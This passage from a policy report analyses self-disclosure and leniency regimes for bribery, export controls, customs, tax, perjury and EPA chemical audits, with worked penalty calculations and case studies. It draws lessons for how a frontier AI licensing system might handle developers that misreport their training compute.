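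The wording of the duty to report would also matter. If the law required an update only when the facts change, a developer whose figure was once true but had gone out of date would have to report it, while one that had lied from the beginning might not, because the facts hadn't changed. If the rules for AI licences copied the Justice Department's test, only the liar's correction would then count as voluntary.

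### Does reporting pay?

The Justice Department reported five corporate declinations in 2025 for all types of crime combined, which Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* describes as an increase over the past few years. At least three companies had received declinations under the new policy by the end of July 2026. The first was Balt, which had bribed a physician whom prosecutors considered a foreign official. Balt gave up $1.2 million in profits and paid no fine, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights Summer 2026*, but prosecutors indicted a former executive and a former consultant. The others were Bosch and the optometry group Campus Eye, whose case Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reported.

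Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company, shows how much a company can pay without credit for self-reporting. Its customs brokers paid Mexican officials more than $400,000 in bribes to avoid border inspections of its rail shipments. In July 2026 it accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but suspend it while the company meets their conditions. A&O Shearman's *FCPA settlement tied to cartel bribes at U.S./Mexico border* gives the fine as $9,769,521 and the forfeiture as $414,351. A declination would have spared Scoular the fine, which was nearly 24 times the forfeiture.

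Smartmatic, a voting machine maker, fared even worse. Prosecutors indicted it, although it says it cooperated extensively. Pillsbury notes that nothing in the indictment or the Department's public statements suggests that the company reported itself before prosecutors took open steps in the case.

These cases make reporting look like an obvious choice. But a comparison of known cases leaves out the companies that said nothing and got away with it. Suppose 100 companies have each paid a bribe like the one in the table. Twenty report and pay $10 million each. The other 80 stay silent, and prosecutors catch 16 of them, who cooperate and pay $30 million each:

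| | Companies | Average paid, in $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 20 | 10 |
| Silent and caught | 16 | 30 |
| Silent and never caught | 64 | 0 |
| All silent companies | 80 | 6 |

Companies that stayed silent paid less on average than those that reported, as the last row shows. Published settlements reveal only the first two rows, which make reporting look two thirds cheaper. A board deciding whether to report needs the average in the last row, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many bribes stay hidden.

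Companies that report may also have smaller violations, better controls or less senior culprits than those that don't, which would have earned them milder treatment anyway. Or they may have expected to be caught. Balt settled with the French authorities at the same time, and a company facing investigators in two countries has less to lose by reporting than one that nobody is investigating. If most reports come from companies that expect to be caught, the policy speeds up cases more than it reveals hidden ones. The rise in declinations could mean that more companies are reporting, or that prosecutors are more willing to let them off.

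The declinations also leave out most of the collateral cost. The Department publishes them, so other authorities and business partners can read about the misconduct. A Swiss security-printing company, Koenig & Bauer Banknote Solutions, disclosed related conduct to the Swiss authorities and settled with them in 2017. Nine years later, in October 2026, it agreed to pay Brazil about 69 million reais over contracts with the Brazilian mint, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Brazil gave the company credit for cooperating.

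Lawyers who advise on these decisions are not convinced that the 2026 policy changes much. JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* finds no significant new incentives in it and warns that disclosure still carries significant risk.

### What happened when the threat weakened

In theory, even a generous offer of leniency fails if companies stop expecting to be caught. The Trump administration's changes to enforcement in 2025 were a test of this. On 5 February the Attorney General told prosecutors to concentrate on bribery linked to drug cartels and other transnational criminal organisations. Five days later the President ordered a 180-day pause on new FCPA enforcement (Bitkower, Stanford and colleagues, 2025, *The Trump Administration Calls for a Pause on New FCPA Enforcement*).

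The pause ended after about four months, when the Department issued new guidelines in June, but its effects lasted longer. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) describes prosecutors dropping indicted cases on the eve of trial and the apparent disbanding of a specialised SEC unit. Anderson's *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement* reports that the Department also ended some investigations and settlements early. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) calls enforcement almost non-existent in the first three quarters of 2025. The Department resolved only two corporate cases that year, which Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) counts as the fewest in many years. One of the two was a declination for the insurer Liberty Mutual. The pace was still slow in the first quarter of 2026.

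In the earlier example, an employee's complaint raised the chance of detection to 50%, which made a declination cheaper than silence. If weaker enforcement means the same complaint raises it only to 20%, silence costs $6 million on average and the company doesn't report. In May 2025, in the middle of the pause, the Department made its offer of a declination more certain, but a company that no longer expects to be prosecuted has little reason to take it.

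The threat of prosecution didn't disappear, however. The limitation period for bribery is five years, and prosecutors can extend it by up to three if they need evidence from abroad, as Proskauer warned clients who might think that "happy days are here again". Prosecutors could therefore charge a bribe paid in February 2025 until February 2030, or 2033 with the extension, and the next president takes office in January 2029. If a board puts its chance of being caught at 5% before then and 30% afterwards, the combined chance is about a third, which would make the board in the example roughly indifferent between reporting and staying silent. Prosecutors also continued to pursue individuals, and in 2025 they obtained the first FCPA indictment of a corporation in 15 years.

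Weak enforcement could even encourage some companies to report. A company that once paid a bribe might prefer to settle with lenient prosecutors under the current administration rather than risk facing stricter ones later. This only makes sense if the company expects enforcement to recover, and Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, thinks the damage goes beyond the pause, since staffing cuts have also weakened American anti-corruption work.

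The number of settlements can't yet show which of these effects was larger. Scoular settled seven years after its bribes ended in 2019. Liberty Mutual probably reported well before the pause that preceded its declination. If companies stopped reporting in 2025, the resulting drop in settlements would mostly appear in the late 2020s.

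## Disclosing export-control violations

An American company that wants to sell certain sensitive goods abroad must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The application states what the goods are, who will receive them and what they are for. BIS can check some of this, but it can't follow every shipment to its destination. Export licensing is probably the existing licence system most similar to a frontier AI licence.

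BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, part 764 of the export regulations, prohibits anyone from making a false or misleading statement, or concealing a material fact, in connection with an export control document, such as a licence application. The ban also covers statements made through someone else or to other federal agencies. Wilful violations of the export rules are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

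A statement also stays in effect after the firm makes it. If a material fact or intention changes, the firm must tell BIS in writing as soon as it learns anything from which a reasonably prudent person would know that the change has happened or may happen. Under a similar rule, a developer that truthfully declared 9 × 10^25 operations and then decided to add 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would have to report the change as soon as it decided, before the training began. It is less clear whether the duty covers a statement that was false from the start, since nothing has changed, but a firm that lied has already broken the ban on false statements.

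The Commerce Department handles the same problem differently for private satellites that photograph the Earth. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Routine compliance and monitoring*, a licence holder must certify every year that each material fact in its licence remains accurate. If a fact is no longer accurate, the holder must supply the correct one, explain the discrepancy and ask how to put it right. The advantage is that someone has to check the facts by a fixed date, whereas a duty to report changes immediately has no effect until someone notices a change.

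A duty to correct statements would rule out leniency for correcting them under the Justice Department's test for voluntary disclosure, but mostly doesn't under BIS's. BIS considers whether the disclosure arrives before any federal agency has learned substantially the same thing from another source and started an inquiry, not whether the firm was required to disclose. The exception is the rules against taking part in foreign boycotts. Under those rules, if a report the firm had to file reveals a violation, BIS treats that report as information from another source, and the firm can lose its credit if an inquiry starts before it discloses.

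### From the first notice to the penalty

The firm first decides whether its violation is minor or significant. A significant violation involves at least one aggravating factor, such as recklessness, managers' awareness of the conduct or harm to national security. Minor violations include immaterial errors in export filings and records lost in a flood.

For minor violations, the firm sends a short account and can combine a quarter's violations in one spreadsheet. BIS normally replies within 60 days with a warning letter or a letter closing the case. In *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, BIS asks the firm to explain why it considers the violations minor, and officials can demand a full account if they suspect otherwise. This fast track gives firms an obvious opportunity for partial disclosure, because they can present a serious violation as a clerical one. Kaplow and Shavell would have the authority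 examine some minor confessions at random, but BIS asks for more information only when something looks wrong.

A firm with a significant violation sends a first notice as soon as possible, giving its name and the general nature and extent of the violation. Senior management must know about the notice and authorise it, so a compliance officer acting alone can't disclose on the firm's behalf. The firm then has 180 days to deliver a full account. If it meets the deadline, everything in the account counts as disclosed on the day of the first notice, including violations that the notice didn't mention. The first notice therefore works rather like a marker in a cartel case, and lets a firm report before it has all the facts. A firm that needs longer can ask for an extension, but BIS may require it to agree to extend the limitation period as well. If the account is late, the firm may lose some or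 all of its credit.

BIS recommends that the firm review the previous five years. The firm's account must explain how the violations occurred, identify everyone involved and include the relevant documents, such as licence applications. An official of the firm then certifies that the account is true. The ban on false statements applies to the account, so lying in it is a separate violation. Leaving out a past violation normally doesn't break the rules, but the firm gets no credit for what it omits. Strabag was in a similar position after hiding its three projects.

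Full disclosure also carries risks. BIS can bar a firm from exporting, which may hurt more than a fine, and its penalty guidelines make a ban more likely when a firm has committed several unrelated violations. A firm that searches five years of records and confesses to everything could therefore increase its risk of a ban. It also needs BIS's permission to service, use or resell the goods, because it knows that a violation may have occurred. Under an equivalent rule, an AI developer would need permission to keep running its model, and the revenue at stake could easily exceed any fine.

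Once officials have investigated, they can close the case, send a warning letter, seek a penalty or refer the matter to the Justice Department. The guidelines that BIS uses for settlements set a base penalty, which officials then adjust up or down. For an unlicensed shipment worth $1 million, the base penalty would be:

| | The firm disclosed it | BIS found out some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $500,000 | Up to $1 million |
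| Egregious | Up to $1 million | Up to $2 million |

The $2 million is the statutory maximum, which is the higher of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum per violation ($364,992 in 2024). Whether a case is egregious depends mainly on wilfulness, awareness and harm.

Disclosure thus halves the base penalty. A firm certain to pay that half should confess only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 50%, so for such a firm the offer is poor. But BIS has resolved nearly all disclosures with a warning or a no-action letter, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. If, say, for illustration, one disclosure in ten led to the $500,000 penalty, confessing would cost $50,000 on average and be worthwhile at any detection probability above 5%. The offer is therefore generous to a firm whose violation is small enough to end in a letter. A firm that has sold missile parts can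 expect to pay, so its threshold is still near 50%.

### Making silence more expensive

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) recounts that BIS issued three policy memoranda on disclosure between June 2022 and January 2024, then wrote them into the regulations in September 2024. The 2022 memorandum introduced the fast track. In an April 2023 announcement published by the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, said that if a firm uncovered a significant possible violation and chose not to report it, BIS would treat that choice as an aggravating factor.

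This raises the penalty for staying silent without reducing the penalty for confessing, so it doesn't weaken deterrence the way a deeper discount can. If non-disclosure raises the penalty for the $1 million shipment to $1.5 million, the firm should confess when the probability of detection is above a third, instead of a half. But BIS can't exceed the statutory maximum, so a firm whose violation would already draw the full $2 million faces no extra penalty for hiding it.

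The rule also applies only to a firm that found the violation and then decided not to report it, so a firm can avoid the rule by not looking for violations. BIS has to prove that the firm made that decision, presumably from internal emails or a witness. BIS does count it against a firm if the firm had reason to know about a violation, which limits the advantage of not looking. Still, under a similar rule for AI licences, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to recalculate its training compute unless it is prepared to report the result.

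The 2024 rule also increased the penalties. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Codifies VSD Policies, Removes Caps on Non-Egregious Base Export Penalties*, the base penalty for a violation that wasn't egregious used to be capped at $125,000 if the firm disclosed it and $250,000 if it didn't, even for a billion-dollar sale. The rule removed those caps. It also removed the guidelines' percentage ranges for particular mitigating factors, such as up to 25% off for a first offence, because BIS thought firms were treating them as entitlements. Officials can now fit the penalty to the case more easily, but firms will find it harder to predict the penalty if they disclose a violation. American antitrust officials did the opposite in 1993, when they replaced discretion with fixed conditions.

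Another change gives firms a reason to report each other. If a firm's tip about someone else leads to enforcement action, BIS counts it as exceptional cooperation, and the firm can use that credit if it later faces enforcement itself. An exporter acting alone has no cartel partner who might report it, but its competitors and suppliers can now benefit from doing so.

BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) reported that disclosures of significant violations were nearly 30% higher in the 12 months after the policies than in the 12 months before. Tips from industry that produced usable leads rose by nearly 20%. Axelrod called these increases evidence that the policies were working.

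The 30% increase is fairly weak evidence. BIS gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 30 disclosures to 39 or from 300 to 390. It also didn't say which 12 months it meant, although the memoranda were spread over a year and a half. In April 2023 BIS had seen no material change in the total number of disclosures since the fast track began, so the increase probably came after the threat to penalise non-disclosure. That would fit the theory, since quicker paperwork does little for a firm with a serious violation to hide. But the United States also greatly expanded its controls on exports to Russia and on advanced chips for China in 2022. If firms committed 30% more serious violations and disclosed the same share as before, disclosures of them would also rise by 30%.

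### Bosch and the others

The German company Bosch has become the standard example used to encourage disclosure. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold about $72.4 million of sensors and software to Huawei without a licence. The goods were made outside the United States, but American rules cover foreign goods sold to Huawei if the factory equipment came from certain US technology. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026) report in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* that Bosch's US export-control team had two people. Other companies had asked Bosch about the rule several times, and one of them mentioned a $300 million penalty that the disk-drive maker Seagate had paid for breaking it.

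Bosch disclosed the sales while its internal investigation was under way. In June 2026 prosecutors declined to charge Bosch on condition that it give up $11,430,098 in profits, according to the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. BIS imposed a penalty of $36,184,680, exactly half the value of the sales.

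The two sums overlap, because BIS explained that Bosch would pay only about $3.6 million of the disgorgement, with the rest suspended, and that BIS would deduct that payment from its own penalty. The declination therefore didn't increase the total, which stayed at about $36 million, or roughly three times the profit. Under the old caps, the base penalty for the 109 violations that BIS charged could not have exceeded $13.6 million. Removing the caps made Bosch's confession far more expensive. But it also raised the maximum reduction in the base penalty for disclosure from $13.6 million to $36.2 million, because the base penalty without disclosure could now have been $72.4 million.

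It is hard to say how much Bosch gained from the declination. Only wilful violations of the export rules are crimes, and Rosenbaum and colleagues describe Bosch's as not wilful, so prosecutors may have declined a case they would have struggled to win.

Extreme Networks had a weaker case than Bosch and reported at a worse time. Its Russian subsidiary sold networking equipment to a manufacturer of anti-aircraft missiles between 2018 and 2022. Morrison Foerster recounts that a whistleblower raised concerns in April 2022. The company investigated, then reopened its investigation some months later after receiving more allegations. It was still investigating when a journalist called in October, and it went to prosecutors days before the article came out. Prosecutors gave it credit for investigating in good faith. In its near-miss agreement, Extreme accepted a fine of about $488,000 and forfeited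 the same amount, on sales of less than $500,000. Both companies reported before they had all the facts, but Extreme might have done as well as Bosch if it had written to prosecutors in the summer.

The Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit that distributed flight-control software for NASA, reported an employee within days of learning that he had knowingly sent software to a Chinese university on a restricted list. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the association in April 2025, and the employee was sentenced to 20 months in prison. The association had begun investigating only because NASA asked about sales to Chinese buyers, so the government already knew part of what had happened.

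A declination settles only the criminal side, and some companies that disclosed to BIS still paid large civil penalties:

| Company | Value of the sales, in $ million | BIS penalty, in $ million | Penalty as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | 17.1 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Integra (2024) | 6.67 | 3.3 | 49% |
| Exyte (2026) | 2.85 | 1.5 | 53% |
| Bosch (2026) | 72.4 | 36.2 | 50% |

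Exyte, a German engineering company, seems to have been penalised harshly. Its Chinese subsidiary had suppliers deliver items such as flowmeters to a restricted chip factory. Most buyers can get such items without a licence, and the subsidiary hadn't realised that deliveries to this factory required one. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke calls the penalty unusual and warns that if BIS becomes tougher on firms that disclose violations, more firms may deal with them internally.

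Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million in February 2026 for shipping equipment to China through South Korea. In *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, Edwards (2026) credits Exyte with a disclosure but mentions none by Applied Materials. The size of the penalty also suggests that Applied Materials made none. It reflected the statutory maximum of twice the value of the sales, while the penalty in a disclosed case starts at no more than half the maximum. Rosenbaum and colleagues don't say whether Seagate disclosed anything, so its $300 million penalty can't be used to show how much a company pays when it doesn't disclose.

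Applied Materials may not have thought it had anything to disclose, because its trade department had concluded that equipment "substantially transformed" in South Korea no longer counted as American. That test exists in customs law but not in the export rules. An AI developer that has convinced itself that abandoned training branches don't count would also think it had nothing to disclose.

The cases in the table don't establish that disclosure reduces a penalty from about 200% of the value, as in Applied Materials' case, to 53% or less. The companies differ in what they sold, to whom, and how much their managers knew. There are also very few cases, particularly criminal ones. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, count four public resolutions in the decade before the Justice Department's 2026 policy. In two of those, including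 the space research association's, the organisation was more a victim of its employee than an offender.

As with bribery, the published cases leave out firms that kept quiet and were never caught. For export controls, they also leave out most firms that disclosed, because those firms receive an unpublished letter. The published cases therefore make the penalties for firms that disclose look heavier than they usually are.

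### One confession, several authorities

An exporter may have to answer to BIS, to prosecutors and, if the buyer is under sanctions, to the Treasury. BIS can settle only its own case. Under its regulations, a disclosure doesn't prevent a referral to the Justice Department, and prosecutors decide for themselves how much weight to give the disclosure. They generally give no credit for one made only to BIS.

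The risk of prosecution can be enough to keep a firm quiet. Suppose BIS fines a firm 10 if it confesses and 20 if it is caught, and has a 60% chance of catching a violation. Silence costs 12 on average, so the firm confesses. Now suppose that, whether the firm confessed or was caught, there is a 20% chance that prosecutors take up the case, at a further cost of 40. This adds 8 on average to any violation that becomes known. Confessing now costs 18, while silence costs 60% of 28, or 16.8, so the firm stays silent.

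If the firm also writes to the prosecutors, and this halves the penalty they would seek, confessing costs 14 and is again the better choice. But the letter may also attract their attention, and if that doubles the chance of a prosecution to 40%, the cost goes back up to 18. A firm that isn't sure whether its violation was wilful has to guess these probabilities before deciding whom to tell. Fagell and colleagues add that it is unclear how the Justice Department's headquarters and its local offices will share these cases.

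Authorities can also disagree about whether a disclosure was voluntary. The Treasury accepted Extreme Networks' disclosure as voluntary (Mr. Sanctions, *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations*, 2026), but prosecutors did not. The Treasury considered the case egregious. It started from half the statutory maximum, which was about $3.4 million, and reduced that by 10%. It then counted the criminal fine towards its penalty, leaving about $1.04 million to pay. In total, Extreme owed roughly $2 million, more than four times its revenue from the sales, and the matter took four years to resolve.

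The agencies try not to penalise a firm twice for the same conduct, but they agree on this only after the firm has had to decide whether to disclose. BIS's guidelines allow officials to reduce a civil penalty because of a criminal one, but also to seek a larger civil penalty when there is no criminal one. The Defense Department can also suspend a firm from government contracts over export violations, and the State Department can refuse arms-export licences to a firm that has been indicted.

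A firm must also guess how enforcement will change while its case is open. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, and that pending legislation could raise fines further. Troutman Pepper Locke expects BIS to get much more money for enforcement, but notes that the agency has lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff. Higher penalties make disclosure more attractive only if BIS still has staff who can find the firms that don't disclose.

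### False statements in export cases

None of these companies admitted to a false statement in a licence application, which would be the best precedent for an AI licence. Most had never applied for a licence for the sales in question.

The case of the camera maker Teledyne FLIR is the closest to that of the developer that understated its compute. A foreign-made product can be exempt from the American rules if controlled US parts make up a small enough share of its value. According to Edwards, BIS alleged that Teledyne had undervalued those parts since at least 2013, and so wrongly concluded that some cameras it sent from Sweden to China were exempt. Like a developer calculating its training compute, Teledyne worked out for itself the number that determined whether the rules applied. BIS never saw that number because Teledyne didn't apply for a licence for those cameras. A Teledyne affiliate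 that did have a licence failed to keep the records it required of product demonstrations in China. Teledyne paid $1 million for these and other violations, and Edwards doesn't mention a disclosure.

Two of the companies that disclosed had been deceived by their own staff. Extreme's Russian employees entered a different company as the buyer in its customer database and told the missile maker's staff to register under that company's name, which led to false export filings. Extreme's compliance office reviewed and approved all nine orders in the Treasury case, although seven listed the missile maker's own email or office address. At the space research association, the employee invented evidence that he had checked the buyers and gave it to the association's lawyers to pass on to NASA. In both cases, people other than the liars confessed. This matches the pattern expected for bribery, where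 leniency mostly appeals to leaders who have just found out about the wrongdoing.

False statements are probably more common in export cases than the published penalties suggest. BIS's guidelines describe an exporter that misclassifies a product, ships it without the required licence and repeats the mistake in its export filing. The exporter has committed three violations, two of them false statements, but BIS generally doesn't bring several charges over a single export. When the error in the filing is immaterial, BIS handles the correction on its fast track and closes the matter with a letter. Exporters may well be correcting false filings every week, but BIS doesn't publish the number of corrections.

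## Correcting a false filing to customs, tax and environmental authorities

Few of the exporters in the published cases confessed to a false filing. Importers, taxpayers and chemical companies correct theirs often enough that American law has special rules for them, and it has another rule for witnesses who lie in court. The rules differ most in how they treat people who lied on purpose:

| Rule | Who can use it | Deadline | If the filer lied | What the filer still pays |
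|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs prior disclosure | Importers | Before a formal investigation begins, or before the importer knows of one | Still eligible, at a higher price | Duty, plus interest or (for fraud) a penalty |
| Qualified amended tax return | Taxpayers | Before the tax authority contacts the taxpayer or certain third parties | Excluded | Tax and interest |
| Recantation of perjury | Witnesses in court or before a grand jury | During the same proceeding, before the lie does harm or comes to light | Eligible | Nothing |
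| 1991 chemical audit programme | Companies that registered in time | Fixed dates in 1991 and 1992 | Eligible, but only for civil claims | $6,000 or $15,000 per study, up to $1 million |
| General false-statements law | Nobody | None | A crime | A fine, and up to five years in prison for individuals |

### Customs: a discount even for fraud

An importer tells customs what its goods are, where they come from and what they are worth. If it finds that a declaration was false, it can report this in a prior disclosure. Under U.S. law (*19 USC 1592*), it must then pay any missing duty. If it was negligent, or even grossly negligent, it pays only interest on top of that. If it committed fraud, it also pays a penalty of up to 100% of the missing duty.

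Suppose an importer declares $1 million of goods as worth $600,000, the duty is 10%, and the goods are worth $1.2 million on the American market. The missing duty is $40,000, and the maximum penalties on top of it are:

| | Customs finds the violation | The importer discloses in time |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $80,000 | Interest only |
| Gross negligence | $160,000 | Interest only |
| Fraud | $1.2 million | $40,000 |

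The importer that lied has a stronger reason to confess than the negligent one. Including the duty, it pays $80,000 if it confesses and up to $1.24 million if it's caught, so it should confess if it puts the chance of the maximum penalty above about 6.5%. The negligent importer pays $40,000 plus interest if it confesses and up to $120,000 if it's caught, so its threshold is about a third. Customs can settle for less than the maximum, which raises both thresholds. An importer can't profit from planning to lie and then confess, because it would pay twice what the lie saved. But it could still lie and confess only when detection starts to look likely.

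The deadline for disclosure is fairly loose. Under the U.S. Code, an importer qualifies for leniency if it discloses "before, or without knowledge of" a formal investigation. If customs opened a file in May without the importer knowing, a disclosure in June still counts. Under its bribery policy, the Justice Department would generally deny credit in that situation. Customs therefore sometimes reduces penalties for disclosures of information it already has, but an importer can be fairly sure whether it qualifies before disclosing.

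A false compute figure wouldn't deprive an AI licensing authority of any revenue, so the closest comparison is a false customs declaration that leaves the duty unchanged. An importer who discloses a fraud of this kind faces a penalty of at most 10% of the goods' dutiable value, or $100,000 for the goods in the example. An importer who discloses a negligent error would pay nothing, because there is no unpaid duty on which to charge interest.

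An importer that lied therefore has good reason to call the lie carelessness when it confesses. If the case goes to court, the government must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 19, §1592*, and the importer holds most of the evidence. Customs still learns the correct value, even if it never finds out whether the importer lied.

PolicyRisk also describes a stricter rule for certificates of origin under several trade agreements. An exporter or producer that issued a false certificate escapes a penalty only if it promptly and voluntarily notifies everyone who received the certificate. An AI developer's false statement could likewise mislead customers or foreign regulators who relied on the licence, as well as the licensing authority.

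### Tax: full forgiveness, except for fraud

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, charges penalties as a percentage of the underpayment, usually 20% for carelessness and 75% for fraud. eCFR's *Underpayment*, the text of the tax regulation, defines this amount as

Underpayment = W − (X + Y − Z)

W is the tax actually due and X is the tax shown on the return. Y is any further tax the IRS had already assessed, and Z is any rebate. Suppose a taxpayer owed $150,000 but reported $100,000, and Y and Z are zero. The underpayment is $50,000 and the penalty for carelessness is $10,000. If the taxpayer files a qualified amended return showing the missing $50,000, the IRS treats that amount as part of X, so the underpayment and the penalty both fall to zero. The taxpayer still owes the missing $50,000, with interest.

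If the original return was fraudulent, the added amount doesn't count towards X. The underpayment stays at $50,000 and the fraud penalty at $37,500, however early the taxpayer amends. The tax law blog Procedurally Taxing and Current Federal Tax Developments' *Original Return Amounts, Rather Than Those on Amended Return* describe Tax Court decisions that upheld fraud penalties despite a later correction. A tax cheat who corrects the return honestly therefore gains nothing from this rule and gives the IRS evidence. One who files an amended return and calls the omission an oversight may do much better, because the IRS has to prove the fraud.

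A taxpayer can also miss the deadline without knowing it. The chance to file a qualified amended return ends when the IRS first contacts the taxpayer about examining the return, but it can also end when the IRS contacts someone else. In one of the regulation's examples, the IRS serves a credit card company with a "John Doe" summons, which demands records for 2001 and 2002 on a group of customers whose names the IRS doesn't yet know. From the day it is served, a customer in the group can't file a qualified amended return about the account for those years, or for 2003 if he kept the account, even if the IRS has never contacted him. A customer who first got a card in 2003 was outside the group and can still file one for that year.

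This rule gives people a reason to correct their returns before the IRS starts asking banks for records. An AI licensing authority could adopt a similar rule, ending leniency for a cloud company's large customers on the day the authority demands the company's records. It would have to decide whether a customer that didn't know about the demand should lose leniency.

Under the regulation, once the IRS announces a settlement offer for a tax shelter, people who used the shelter can normally no longer file a qualified amended return about it. They therefore can't wait to see the settlement terms and then choose whichever is cheaper, the standing policy or the temporary amnesty.

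### Taking back a lie

American law treats a lie in court more leniently than a lie to an agency, at least if the speaker takes it back. Under section 1623 of the criminal code, a witness who recants can't be prosecuted under that section. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes*, the witness must recant in the same continuous proceeding and plainly admit that the testimony was false. Asking to "clarify" it isn't enough. The lie must not yet have substantially affected the proceeding, and it must not have become clear that the lie has been or will be exposed.

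Courts disagree about whether the witness has to meet both of those last conditions. The statute, as quoted in a Ninth Circuit opinion, joins them with "or", but several appeals courts have read it as "and". Suppose a witness lies on Monday, learns on Tuesday that prosecutors have a recording, and recants on Wednesday before anyone has relied on the testimony. Courts that require both conditions would reject the recantation as too late. The Eighth Circuit, which requires only one, would accept it. Reading the statute as "or" leads more witnesses to tell the truth eventually, but it also lets a witness lie and wait to see whether prosecutors can prove it.

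Section 1001, the general law against false statements to the federal government, has no exception for people who correct their statements. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* quotes a court's conclusion that there is "no safe harbor for recantation or correction". A very quick correction may still help the speaker, because prosecutors have to prove that the lie could have influenced the agency. The maximum fine for an organisation is normally $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is higher.

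Two cases show how much the timing of a correction matters. In 1976 an accountant named Fern told a tax auditor that his client had forgotten to deduct a $25,000 gift to a church, and the auditor added the deduction to her worksheet. The client had in fact told Fern that he didn't want to claim it, and Fern had since repaid him the money as a loan. Fern said that the client wouldn't claim the deduction only after the IRS had asked for proof and received conflicting letters from the church. Dyer (1983), in *United States of America v. Ronald N. Fern*, upheld his conviction, noting that he apparently changed his story only after the IRS became suspicious. Dyer contrasted this with an airline passenger, Cowden, who amended his customs declaration before an officer revealed that he had found undeclared cash. The court in Cowden's case thought it would be unfair for an officer to hide his discovery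 and then refuse the correction.

Correcting a lie before charges are brought isn't enough by itself to avoid liability. In *United States v. Kishk*, the defendant eventually told FBI agents that he had come to the country for flying lessons. The court held that his earlier statement was still false.

Section 1001 would presumably apply to an AI licence application filed with a federal agency. Because it covers only knowing and wilful falsehoods, a developer that miscounted would have little to fear from it. But a developer that lied would be confessing to a crime by correcting the figure, and the licensing authority couldn't promise on its own that prosecutors wouldn't bring charges. Lawmakers could remove this particular deterrent by copying the recantation rule into the licensing law.

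### Chemical companies open their files

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. By 1991 the EPA believed that companies had failed to report studies they should have reported. Some companies had found tumours or birth defects in laboratory animals, weighed all the other evidence, and decided that the risk wasn't substantial. The agency thought companies had to report such findings without weighing them first. The companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation, which the agency denied.

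The EPA therefore offered an amnesty window under its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that joined agreed to search its files and hand over every study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. At the time, the law allowed penalties of up to $25,000 for each day a violation lasted, so a single study reported a year late could in theory have cost over $9 million.

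The cap matters most for companies with a lot to report. A company with 50 animal studies would pay $300,000, and one with 167 would reach the cap. A company with 400 would pay an average of $2,500 per study and would have no financial reason to hold back the last 233, because they would add nothing to its bill.

A company had to sign up before its audit, when it might not know how much it would find. Firms may avoid an internal search because they might have to report the results, and BIS's penalties for non-disclosure can make this worse. Signing up first reduces that problem. The company admitted that each study it submitted was a violation, gave up its right to a hearing, and had a senior official certify the final report. In return, the EPA settled its civil and administrative claims over those studies, but the agreement didn't rule out criminal charges.

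The EPA kept the right to impose its ordinary penalties for any study that a participating company had reviewed but wrongly left out. Kaplow and Shavell recommend roughly this to deter partial disclosure, although the agreement didn't commit the EPA to checking a particular share of the files. Companies that hadn't joined could also expect the ordinary penalties, and the EPA announced that it would actively pursue these companies.

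The original timetable gave companies until May 1991 to register and until October to finish. This was too short for companies with large archives. The EPA (1991) soon allowed more time, but warned that it would look unfavourably on extension requests from companies that hadn't submitted anything yet. This was sensible because it discouraged companies from using an extension just to delay.

*A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) reports that about 125 companies registered and submitted thousands of studies by the end of the first phase in October 1992. Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016) report in *Toxic Substances* that the EPA received just over 20,000 substantial-risk submissions between 1977 and 2016. Even 2,000 studies would be almost a tenth of that total.

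This is probably the best evidence that an amnesty can bring out safety information that companies had kept back. But much of it may have come from companies that had read an unclear rule in their own favour, as a developer might when deciding whether to count abandoned training branches. The audits forced the EPA to clarify the rule, and in April 1992 it issued new guidance in response to lists of hard cases from companies. It had less success with the rules on environmental contamination, where it withdrew part of its old guidance and postponed that phase of the programme until it could write better guidance. An amnesty for AI licence statements would raise the same difficulty if nobody had settled the counting rules beforehand.

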